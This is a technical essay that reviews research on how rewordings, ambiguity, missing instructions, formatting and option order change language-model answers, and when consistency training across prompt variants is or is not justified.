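The evidence that wording leaks information is strong for single percentages but much weaker for the disease problem. To justify people's choices there, the word "saved" would have to favour the certain option over the gamble, even though it describes both. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie showed participants the full consequences of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described that option by the number of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But whichever option they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble with a mixture of "saved" and "die", which the original problem never does. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues said that nobody had yet established that leaked information explains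 this effect.

Implicature may explain part of the framing effect. "200 people will be saved" can suggest that at least 200 will be, which makes the certain option sound better than "400 people will die" does. Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when the option's wording also included the number who would not be saved. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that implicature explains the whole effect, since similar effects occur with gambles over money, where "at least" is a less natural reading.

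They have another defence that doesn't depend on information. A person may have no settled preference between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving 600. If neither option is better by their own values, it isn't a mistake to choose one after the "saved" wording and the other after the "die" wording. As with the risotto and the curry, a consistency loss would penalise a harmless difference.

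Ordinary people disagree about whether wording should matter. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to imagine a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two descriptions matched. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of wording influence her. Reading arguments for either view made no significant difference. These results give a trainer little reason to assume that users want every such effect removed, although Kahneman had written that people who show framing effects wish they didn't.

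### Language models and questions the prompt settles

The clearest cases of error are in arithmetic. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) introduces 300 problems that compare two people's totals, such as hours worked or money spent. Models had to answer "more", "less" or "equal", and each problem came with 14 prompts. Some prompts were neutral, some asked directly whether one person had more, less or the same, and others opened or closed with a remark, for example that one person often spends more. Such remarks add information, but they can't change the answer because the problem gives the amounts.

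The six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, often erred toward the word in the prompt. For each answer, Shafiei and colleagues measured how often a model gave it on problems where it was wrong. Wrong "equal" answers were rare with neutral prompts but reached 94% in one case when the prompt mentioned equality. The stronger models didn't always follow the pattern. Sonnet 3.7's rate of wrong "more" answers was 51% when an opening remark used "less", 28% when it used "more", and 26% with the neutral prompt. One possible reason is that "more" had to describe the second person, so a model that applied "less" to the first person might answer "more".

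Letting the models reason freely before answering brought most of the error rates below 30%. When the models had to reason in a fixed format, some of the remaining errors were only in the form of the answer. A model might correctly work out that Person B spent more, then write "Person A spends less" and get no credit. Free reasoning helps because the answer depends entirely on the totals, and a model that calculates them doesn't need the hint. These are old models answering easy problems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the best current systems make such mistakes.

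In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) applied a similar idea to moral questions, where there is no agreed answer but a model can still contradict itself. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and sampled 30 responses to each wording. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with one of two statements, "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". To be consistent, a model that agrees with one must disagree with the other, so the pair calls for equivariance.

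The four small open models appeared to endorse the proposed actions 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not". The second figure counts every disagreement with "should not" as an endorsement, but these models agreed with each wording only about a quarter of the time, so they mostly rejected both. Apparent endorsement rose from 25% to 34% for the American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for the Chinese group.

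Rejecting both the "should" and the "should not" statement isn't strictly a contradiction, since an action can be permissible without being required. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, but only one of the 198 responses that two annotators classified took that position. The annotators also found that 39 of the 102 responses scored as endorsements weren't endorsements, usually because the model's reasoning opposed the action. By their classification, the models together endorsed the action 34% of the time after "should" and 26% after "should not". Forcing models to agree or disagree before giving reasons therefore exaggerated the problem, though the mismatch between a model's verdict and its reasoning is also a fault.

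Inference about the writer can't justify the small models' answers. A writer who says that the man should not rob the store probably disapproves of robbery, so a model responding to that disapproval would endorse robbery less, but the small models endorsed it more. The Chinese models did shift in the predicted direction, though the experiment doesn't show whether such an inference was the reason.

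In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, finance and medicine, and also ran simulated robot tasks. They made 54,756 questions from 756 situations. In one situation, a customer wants to take a national chain to a small claims court, and the model has to identify the legal category. A question might name the right category ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"), and either could be phrased negatively ("This is not a courts question, correct?").

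When multiple-choice questions named an option but added nothing else, Gemma 3 4B answered 89.5% correctly if the named option was right and 29.3% if it was wrong. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B answered 67.3% and 61.0% correctly. A user who mentions a category may well have a reason to, but the answer should depend on the customer's story, which is in the prompt. Gemma's 60-point gap is far too large to be a sensible response to the hint.

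Kim and colleagues found that no model answered all the yes-or-no questions about any situation correctly. This result is less informative than it looks because each situation had about 63 questions. Even a model that got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right only about half the time. Average accuracy was also just 52 to 61%, where guessing would give about 50%. Some of the errors may come from the negative questions, because people answer "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" to mean "no, it isn't".

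Some of the variants also change the question. When "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently" is added to a prompt asking whether something is a courts question, the benchmark's correct answer changes from yes to no. The category is the same, but the question now seems to be whether that reason supports it. Rewarding the same answer with and without the added reason would teach the model to ignore the reason.

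### Pairs that match only in some contexts

Tests for social bias show how much the equivalence of two questions can depend on the surrounding text. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared positive and negative questions on three benchmarks, using eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One benchmark, BBQ, includes passages that leave out the information needed to answer. Suppose a passage says only that an older and a younger colleague tried some new software. The correct answer to both "Who struggled with it?" and "Who found it easy?" is that there is no way to tell. Yet with passages that mention disability, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias score of 28 under negative questions, following the stereotype, and −13 under positive ones, leaning against it.

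Lim and colleagues' method calls the model four times for each question, without retraining it. The model answers, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This reduced the gap between positive and negative questions on BBQ by 92% on average.

The instruction to answer alike suits these passages because they don't give the answer. If the passage had described the younger colleague giving up, "Who struggled with it?" and "Who found it easy?" would have different answers, and a model trained to match them would get one wrong. Lim and colleagues also treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype. A model can reasonably challenge both, but they aren't logically equivalent, since one person can be both more rational and more emotional than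 another.

*Framing Matters* goes further from the original facts. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to bring out different values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make an option more vivid. The models' decisions changed in 28.6% of cases on average. Hwang and colleagues also tested ordinary paraphrases, which gives a useful baseline:

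| Model | Rewritten to stress a value | Ordinary paraphrase | Made more vivid | Ordinary paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% | 21.4% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.2% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a plain paraphrase did, so the changes it did cause are probably ordinary prompt sensitivity. Stressing a value changed about twice as many decisions. But one of the examples turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". Hwang and colleagues call such rewrites fact-preserving, and the model judge they used for quality control gave the rewrites high marks for keeping the facts. A moderator deciding whether to remove the post would disagree, because whether it is harmful is most of what they need to know. If a model removes the harmful post and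 keeps the contested one, it may be responding correctly to both prompts.

### What training on framed pairs can remove

Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects are mostly a sensible response to messages that convey different information. That may be too generous to language models, given their errors in arithmetic. But these benchmarks don't measure how often users choose each wording in each circumstance, so they can't show how much of a model's sensitivity to wording is justified when the prompt leaves something unspecified.

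Invariance training could remove a model's justified responses to wording along with its errors. When software rewrites "85% survive" as "15% die", its choice has nothing to do with how good the treatment is. A model trained to respond alike to many such pairs learns that wording carries no information. That is true in the training set, but doctors, patients and managers choose their words partly because of what they know. A trainer can avoid this by pairing the two wordings when the question is how many of 200 patients survive, but not when it is whether the treatment is good.

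## When a rewording settles an ambiguity or changes the task

Changing "85% survive" to "15% die" may alter what a reader infers about the writer, but it doesn't change the stated facts. Other rewordings can add words that rule out one reading of a prompt, or drop a requirement such as a word limit or a one-word answer. A trainer can easily mistake these edits for harmless paraphrases.

### How a vague prompt spreads over several readings

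"When did The Simpsons first air?" has two defensible answers. The family first appeared in short cartoons on April 19, 1987, and the half-hour series began on December 17, 1989. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on detecting ambiguous questions, includes nearly the same question as an example. If the user adds "as a half-hour series" to the question, only the 1989 date is right.

Ambiguous questions are common. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the parts of the data that several workers checked, more than half of the questions had more than one answer. The ambiguity often doesn't show until someone looks up the facts. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two plausible answers because the film premiered in London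 on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Another question is about how many sacks Clay Matthews has in his career, and two American football players have that name. Software rewording the question could write "Clay Matthews III" and so choose one of the players without anyone noticing.

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) treats an ambiguous question as a hidden probability distribution over interpretations. A model's answers to a vague prompt are then a mixture. If x is the prompt, y a response and i a reading of the prompt:

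p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(i | x) · p(y | x, i)

The probability of an answer is its average probability across the possible readings, weighted by how likely each reading is. Suppose a model always gives the correct date under each reading, and treats the question as about the series 70% of the time and about the shorts 30%. Then p(1989 | x) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and p(1987 | x) = 0.3. Adding "as a half-hour series" moves all the weight to the series reading, so the probability of 1989 rises to 1.

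This model responded correctly to both prompts, but a consistency loss would penalise it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between its two sets of probabilities is about 0.12, nearly twice the 0.063 in the Paris and Lyon example, where the model was often wrong.

A spread of answers can also come from ignorance. Another model might be certain that the user means the series but unsure of the year, with 0.7 on 1989 and 0.3 on 1990. Adding "as a half-hour series" doesn't help this model, because it already had the right reading. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses this difference to measure ambiguity. A language model writes several clarifications of the prompt, and the tester compares the spread of answers before and after clarification. The part due to ambiguity is

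H(Y | x) − E[ H(Y | x, c) ]

where c is a clarification and H is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one answer has all the probability. For the model that knows both dates, this is 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 bits. For the model that is unsure of the year, it is 0.88 − 0.88 = 0.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in this measure. A model that has learned only the 1989 date may give it under both readings, which hides the ambiguity. A model sensitive to wording may answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which makes a clear prompt look ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues therefore ignore the answers and count the distinct meanings the clarifications express. On three benchmarks, their best method scored 63.3 at telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones, against 60.9 for the best method that uses answers. A score of 50 is chance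 and 100 is perfect, so neither approach is good enough to screen training pairs without human help.

Different readings of a question can also have the same answer. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. A trainer could safely pair the question with a version that names one of these criteria if the response is just the building's name, but not if the conversation continues with "How tall is it?", because the height depends on the criterion.

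### Why the direction of training matters

"When did The Simpsons first air as a half-hour series?" is a one-way variant of the vague question, because only some of the acceptable answers to the vague question are acceptable for it. If a trainer uses the model's response to the vague question as the target for the specific one, the target is wrong whenever the model answered 1987, which is 30% of the time in the example above. Training on those targets teaches the model to ignore the words "as a half-hour series".

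Bias-augmented consistency training always works in this direction, because the stored response comes from the prompt without the added text. That is appropriate when the added text is a remark such as "I like answer A", but harmful when it identifies which event the user means. A Jensen-Shannon penalty works in both directions at once, raising the probability of 1987 after the specific question and lowering it after the vague one.

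Using the specific prompt's response as the target for the vague one is safer, but it narrows what the model says, as with the vegetarian dishes. The training raises p(i | x) for the series and lowers it for the shorts, and after enough of it the model will never mention 1987.

Adding a variant for the shorts, with its own target, would preserve 1987 as an answer. But the model would then learn to give each date about half the time, because the trainer wrote one variant for each reading. Nahum and colleagues point out that some readings can be much more likely than others. Someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill usually means the American bill, though Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar notes. A training set with one variant per country would teach the model to name the person on each country's note equally often.

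Trainers shouldn't pair the specific variants with each other either. Min and colleagues told their workers to rewrite each ambiguous question so that only one answer was right. Two rewrites of the same question have no acceptable answer in common, even though each shares one with the original. If a trainer puts all three in one equivalence set, the loss will push the model to answer the two rewrites alike.

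### When the vague prompt deserves a different reply

The specific prompt's answer, which has been good enough for the vague prompt so far, is a poor target when the best reply to the vague prompt covers several readings. If users ask when The Simpsons first aired, "The shorts began in 1987 and the half-hour series in 1989" serves all of them, while "1989" is worse for anyone who meant the shorts. The longer reply does little harm when the question is specifically about the half-hour series, since it only adds a date, so in this case the vague prompt supplies the better target.

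Sometimes the best reply to an ambiguous prompt is a clarifying question. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) argues that asking is worthwhile if the user's intent is unclear and the model could answer once the user has explained. If a user asks for a date that differs between a show's shorts and its half-hour series, a model that can't give either date would waste his time by asking which one he wants. Some of the systems reviewed in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) classify questions as ambiguous or clear and ask only about the ambiguous ones. Invariance training on a vague prompt and its specific variant works against this. A user who has already written "half-hour series" doesn't want to be asked whether he means the shorts or the series, but a model trained this way would ask both users or neither.

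A wrong guess does more harm when the model acts on it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four software frameworks, produced 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points. Agents used the most tokens when the context was unclear, about 66,600 more per run than with the complete version. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.

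Some of that 73-point drop was unavoidable, because the scoring applied the original constraints even to agents that never received them. To estimate how much the agents' requests for clarification could have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the average result on the complete version. Many unfinished tasks would have succeeded, but most violations of the constraints would have remained. Agents seldom have a reason to ask about a rule that the prompt doesn't mention. If a trainer paired a complete prompt with one that omits a rule and used the response to the incomplete prompt as the target, the agent would learn to break the rule even when the prompt states it.

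### Prompts that leave out part of the task

Missing instructions may also account for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prompt on film reviews (SST2), news articles (AG News) and MMLU. The minimal prompts, taken from earlier sensitivity studies, contain no instruction. The instruction prompts state the task and list the permitted labels. They tried ten prompts of each kind per dataset on six Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, three of them base models and three tuned to follow instructions.

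The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry shows the average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the standard deviation across the ten prompts. "Label probabilities" means that the researchers picked the label with the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else.

| Version, test and scoring | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base, SST2, label probabilities | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
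| Base, MMLU, label probabilities | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Base, SST2, written answers | 4.1 (3.6) | 72.7 (21.3) |
| Tuned, SST2, written answers | 14.2 (15.4) | 91.3 (1.3) |

The 4.1% is far below chance because the base model usually wrote no label at all. After a film review, models often kept describing the film. The standard deviation in that cell is small only because nearly every minimal prompt failed. When the researchers scored label probabilities on AG News, the pattern reversed, and instruction prompts gave lower accuracy and more spread. Showing the model two examples of each label removed much of the remaining sensitivity and raised the accuracy of the tuned model's written answers to minimal AG News prompts from 8.6% to 78.0%.

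Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right label from the models' internal activations. Minimal prompts affected the probes' results only slightly, and the problem appeared mainly in the last layers. The right answer was mostly present in the activations but didn't come out as a label. A review followed by "Sentiment:" signals the task only through its layout, so more text about the film is also a plausible continuation. Adding an instruction is a simpler fix than training a model to infer the same unstated task from ten different fragments. But these are small, old models, and Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that studies with full instructions have also found large effects of wording.

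Longer prompts leave out requirements too. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits an essential requirement, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For example, a travel assistant might have to warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and software checked whether the responses met all 20. When a check used a model judge, human reviewers agreed with it 95.6% of the time.

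The three models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances. The success rate on an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than double that for a stated one. When developers updated a model, the success rate was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% for an unstated requirement as for a stated one.

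A trainer might pair the full prompt with a shorter one to make the guesses more reliable. Using the full prompt's response as the target for the shorter prompt would make weather warnings a default. That is a decision about how the model should behave. It is reasonable if nearly every user of a travel assistant wants the warnings, but a developer who left them out on purpose would get them anyway. Using the shorter prompt's response as the target for the full prompt would teach the model to omit warnings that the prompt requests. Stating every requirement isn't a complete solution either, since Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19% as the list grew.

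Some experiments deliberately remove information from their variants. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 30 reasoning tasks in vaguer terms, telling it to keep the core question but remove guidance and constraints. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83% on the detailed versions to 60% on the vague ones, and o3-mini's fell from 68% to 34%. On the mathematical problems, average accuracy fell from 92% to 45%. Nobody checked the rewrites by hand, and a mathematical problem without one of its constraints may have a different answer or none. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from questions that no longer determine the answer in the key, rather than from real failures.

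*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) separates these effects better by comparing shopping questions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic recommended business software in response to prompts such as "best CRM", "top CRM" and "best CRM for a SaaS startup". (A CRM is a program for managing customer relationships, and SaaS companies sell software by subscription.) The overlap between two sets of recommendations, meaning the number of brands in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.288 for cosmetic rewordings and 0.135 for rewordings that added a constraint. Two lists of five brands would share about two names in the first case and about one in the second. Users would want some of the further drop, because a startup needs different software from a large company. That reason doesn't justify the low overlap between "best" and "top",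 although a model can reasonably vary its suggestions when many products are equally good.

### Variants that ask for a different kind of output

A rewording can keep the subject and the facts but ask for a different kind of answer. "Explain why the Roman Republic fell" asks how one event led to another, while "List the reasons the Roman Republic fell" asks for short items. A list with a sentence of explanation under each item might satisfy both users, but a bare list would leave out the explanation the first user wanted, and an essay would annoy the second.

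When a rewording drops a length limit, the original is the more specific prompt, which reverses the usual order. A 50-word summary is acceptable for both "Summarize this report in 50 words" and "Summarize this report", but a 400-word summary is acceptable only for the second. If the trainer uses the 400-word summary as the target for both, the model learns to ignore word limits.

Rewording a request for a bare label can cause trouble if the model replies in prose, because the reader is often a program. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and gave all 900 prompts, including the originals, to five compact models from 2025. Some variants changed words or grammar, and others expanded the request. When the original asked for a label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. Only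 about 22% of these responses contained the correct label, and about 78% fell outside the permitted answers. This happened even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token.

Whether such a response is a mistake depends on whether the variant keeps the original's format instruction. Suppose the original ends with "Answer positive or negative only." If the variant ends with "Reply with just 'positive' or 'negative'", a paragraph of prose is a failure. If the variant is "I'd love to know how this reviewer felt about the film", a paragraph is a good reply, and the mistake is treating the two prompts as equivalent. Liu and Meng describe their variants as preserving content, but they judge the responses by the original task's format, which a variant can drop while keeping all the content. The expanded variants are the most likely to have dropped it, since they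 turn a terse instruction into fuller prose.

The type of task predicted the collapse better than the choice of model did, which fits this explanation. If a variant had dropped the format request, every model would tend to abandon the format, whereas poor instruction-following should differ more from model to model. This evidence is only suggestive, because some tasks may invite discussion anyway. The 78% covers all the variants of these prompts, so a trainer would need to separate those that repeat the format request from those that don't before treating it as a failure rate.

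A model can stop using the requested format even when the reworded prompt still asks for it. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories. The original prompt and three rewordings all asked for a reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the same three fields: the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. For seven of the models, the category stayed the same in more than 90% of cases in nearly every comparison between prompts. Five of the eight models also kept producing readable JSON, but the other three often didn't.

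Maiti and Chowdhury describe the requirements as identical across the four prompts. Their wording differs in one detail that matters. The original and the second rewording say that the key phrases must be a "list" and ask for "valid" JSON, while the first and third rewordings leave out both words. The table shows how often four of the models produced readable JSON:

| Prompt | Says "list" and "valid" | Qwen 2.5 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
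|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 98.6% | 38.2% | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| First rewording | No | 31.2% | 28.9% | 14.8% | 96.0% |
| Second rewording | Yes | 97.9% | 88.6% | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Third rewording | No | 30.9% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 96.8% |

Qwen failed mostly on the two prompts without these words. In the failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, it wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that mark a list. This is invalid JSON, so it is still an error, but the missing words probably made it more likely. Olmo did best on the second rewording and worst on the third, which fits this explanation less well. Llama did well on the third rewording and badly on the second, which doesn't fit it at all, so its failures look like ordinary prompt sensitivity.

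A format request can also affect the content of an answer. Parikh gave 44 models 31 prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Pick a word", and then repeated them with the reply requested in JSON. On "Pick a word", the most common answer's share rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36. None of these words is wrong, but a trainer who collects target responses in JSON and then removes the formatting may end up with a narrower range of answers than the plain prompt would have produced.

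## When formatting and order carry meaning

Most layout changes are harmless, and trainers often treat them as the safest prompt variants because every word stays the same. But some alter what the prompt asks for. Reordering needs the same care, since a list of premises supports the same conclusions in any order, but reordering the steps of a recipe may make it fail.

### What a formatting edit can carry

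Replacing the colon in "Question: What is the capital of France?" with a line break leaves the request as it was, because the colon only separates a label from the text after it. Spacing rarely matters either, except in text such as poems and code. The programming language Python uses indentation to group commands:

```
total = 0
for price in [2, 3, 5]:
    total = total + price
    print(total)
```

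This program prints 2, 5 and 10. If the last line loses its indentation, the program prints only 10. A trainer who removes that indentation while tidying a prompt that asks for the program's output changes the correct answer.

Capitalisation can change a word's meaning. "List some Polish brands" asks for companies from Poland, while "List some polish brands" could be about shoe polish. Many people type without capitals, so the lower-case prompt could also be about Poland, which makes the capitalised prompt a one-way variant of it. In chemistry, "Co" is cobalt and "CO" is carbon monoxide. Cho and colleagues' catalogue lists changing a question's capitalisation as harmless, but that is true only if no word's meaning depends on its capitals.

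Quotation marks can separate material from instructions. In the prompt *Translate this into French: "Please reply in English."*, the marks show that the second sentence is the text to translate. Without them, it could be an instruction about the reply.

Layout can also suggest what kind of reply the user expects. Someone who writes in bullet points may want bullet points back, and someone who sends a record in JSON may plan to parse the reply with a program. But people also paste in JSON to get a plain explanation of it. If both variants state the reply format, the layout of the prompt matters much less.

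| Edit | What it can carry | Test before pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Separators and spacing | Usually nothing | Do the words still group in the same way? |
| Indentation | The structure of code or of a nested list | Does software that parses both versions find the same structure? |
| Capitals | Names, symbols, passwords, emphasis | Does any changed word have a second meaning, or need exact capitals? |
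| Quotation marks | The boundary between material and instructions | Can someone who sees only the new version mark where the material starts and ends? |
| Bullet points or JSON | The expected form of the reply | Would one reply, in one format, suit the writers of both? |

### A grammar of equivalent formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to define a whole space of equivalent formats. Its hand-written grammar represents a prompt format as a series of fields such as "Passage: [text]", each made of a label, a separator and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure, label wording and slot contents. They can differ in separators, spacing, label capitalization and numbering style. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER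 - …" but not to "Text: … Reply: …".

The grammar also keeps references intact. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the software rewrites an instruction that mentions A or B to match. One weakness is that the separators include a hyphen. This is harmless before a sentence, but it could turn "Input: 5" into "Input - 5", which a reader may take as minus five.

Sclar and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst prompt formats, called the spread. With ten random formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points for models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. A search over 320 formats with GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. On one task about stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy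 from 4% to 83%. No format was best for every model. When one format beat another on one model, it also beat it on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the scoring used the rigid methods that Hua and colleagues later found could exaggerate sensitivity. The definition remains more useful because it allows no edits to the user's own text.

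### Recent measurements of layout

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, tested a smaller set of edits. They varied whether a space came before each label, whether the label was in capitals, and whether a space followed the colon, which gives eight versions of each prompt. Changing any one of these altered about 10 or 11% of answers on average. GPT-4o was the most consistent model overall but still changed some answers. When asked what machines can do that humans cannot, it chose "fly", "answering questions" or "perform work" depending on the format. That question has more than one defensible answer, so a small change in format could easily switch the model from one to another.

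Three people answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats, and two of them almost never changed an answer. The third gave inconsistent answers to 16% of the questions, but also to 24% when asked each question eight times in the same format, so inattention explains that person's changes better than formatting does. These results support treating the eight formats as equivalent, at least for short factual questions.

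*Brittlebench* includes tests that pad the start and end of a prompt with characters such as spaces, quotation marks or blank lines. The most harmful padding lowered accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.8 points for GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode, and 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the worst of several single runs, so chance inflates it somewhat. The benchmark counts an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer and the information needed to find it stay the same. This standard works for exam questions but is too weak for a chatbot, where quotation marks around a whole request could make it look like a remark the user wants to discuss.

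### The same record in different files

A user can upload a medical record as plain text, as Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists), as JSON, or as CSV, which stores a table as lines of values separated by commas. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, put the same 1,000 records and questions into all four formats and uploaded them to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. On average, the decision differed between at least two formats in 41% of cases. CSV caused the most errors. On one set of health records, average accuracy fell from 93% with plain text to 68% with CSV, and accuracy for Alibaba's service fell by 56 points.

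In one case, the service running GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care first. It correctly gave them equal priority when the input was plain text, but favoured one of them and cited the patients' jobs when the input was CSV.

Two things complicate these results. First, some of the 41% comes from variation between runs, though the format clearly affects how much. On the health records, OpenAI's service gave the same decision in three repeated runs for over 95% of the plain-text, Markdown and JSON files but only 14% of the CSV files. Second, each service processes the file before the model sees its contents. OpenAI's extracts the contents with a code tool, while Anthropic's and Google's split the file up and insert the pieces into the prompt. If this software drops a heading or separates a value from its column, the model has less information, and training it to answer as if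 it had everything would reward guessing.

A trainer should therefore compare the text that reaches the model as well as the files. Files can also differ, for example because a spreadsheet program may read the American postcode 02139 in a CSV file as the number 2139. Zhang and colleagues generated all four files from one internal record, and two experts found no differences in meaning in the 20 groups they checked. With a sample that small, up to about 14% of all groups could still contain a difference.

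Sometimes training the model is unnecessary. When Zhang and colleagues converted the health records from CSV to Markdown before uploading them, the accuracy of OpenAI's service rose from 70% to 99%.

### When order carries meaning

In the earlier example of the tablet and the headache, the order of two clauses told the reader which event came first. Order can also carry other kinds of information:

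- **Steps.** "Save the file and restart the computer" is good advice, but the reverse order may lose the user's work.
- **Rankings.** If a user lists favourite cuisines "in order of preference", moving the last one to the front changes which restaurant to recommend.
- **References.** "I could work in Leeds or York. The former pays more" gives the higher salary to York if the trainer swaps the cities.
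- **Corrections.** "Book Tuesday. No, Wednesday" asks for Wednesday, and the reverse asks for Tuesday.

These parts become safe to move if the text states what their position used to show. One way to test this is to ask someone who hasn't seen the original to restore any order that matters in the shuffled version. If they can do so from dates, numbers or words such as "before", the original positions added no information.

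People can easily misjudge whether order carries meaning. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026), a paper on retrieving facts for language models, gives the example of using three reports about a storm to decide whether a port was right to restrict ships. The paper argues that the reports support "yes" in one order and "premature" in reverse. That argument would work if the reports had no times, but each states its own, from T-96 to T-12, so a careful reader would reach the same answer either way.

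### Shuffling answer options

The options in a multiple-choice question usually stand alone, so their order doesn't matter unless one option refers to others. After a shuffle, "Both A and B" may refer to different answers, and "All of the above" in second place covers only the first option. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark on Portuguese law, had 18 questions with such options, and either kept their original order or shuffled only the options before the last one. Removing options is also risky, because "None of the above" becomes correct if the right answer is removed. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), 3 of the 400 questions still had an "all" or "none of the above" option after the researchers reduced the number of choices.

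Survey scales are a milder case. Shuffling the options on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" makes it awkward to read, but each option keeps its meaning. *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed such a scale instead of shuffling it, and its measure of the models' responses moved only from 0.570 to 0.584.

Small models' answers can depend heavily on the position of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when A was "heat".

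Stronger models are much less sensitive to option order. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% after the shuffle. Across the six larger models, 0.5 to 6.2% of questions switched between right and wrong. For two small models the share was 25 to 30%, but nearly as many answers became right as became wrong. Even without shuffling, those two models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the questions. Much of the switching is therefore probably randomness, which a consistency loss would wrongly treat as an effect of order.

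As with rewording, averages can hide these switches. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a social bias test in which one answer option is "unknown". Using one fixed order changed the measured rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points, but reordering the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions.

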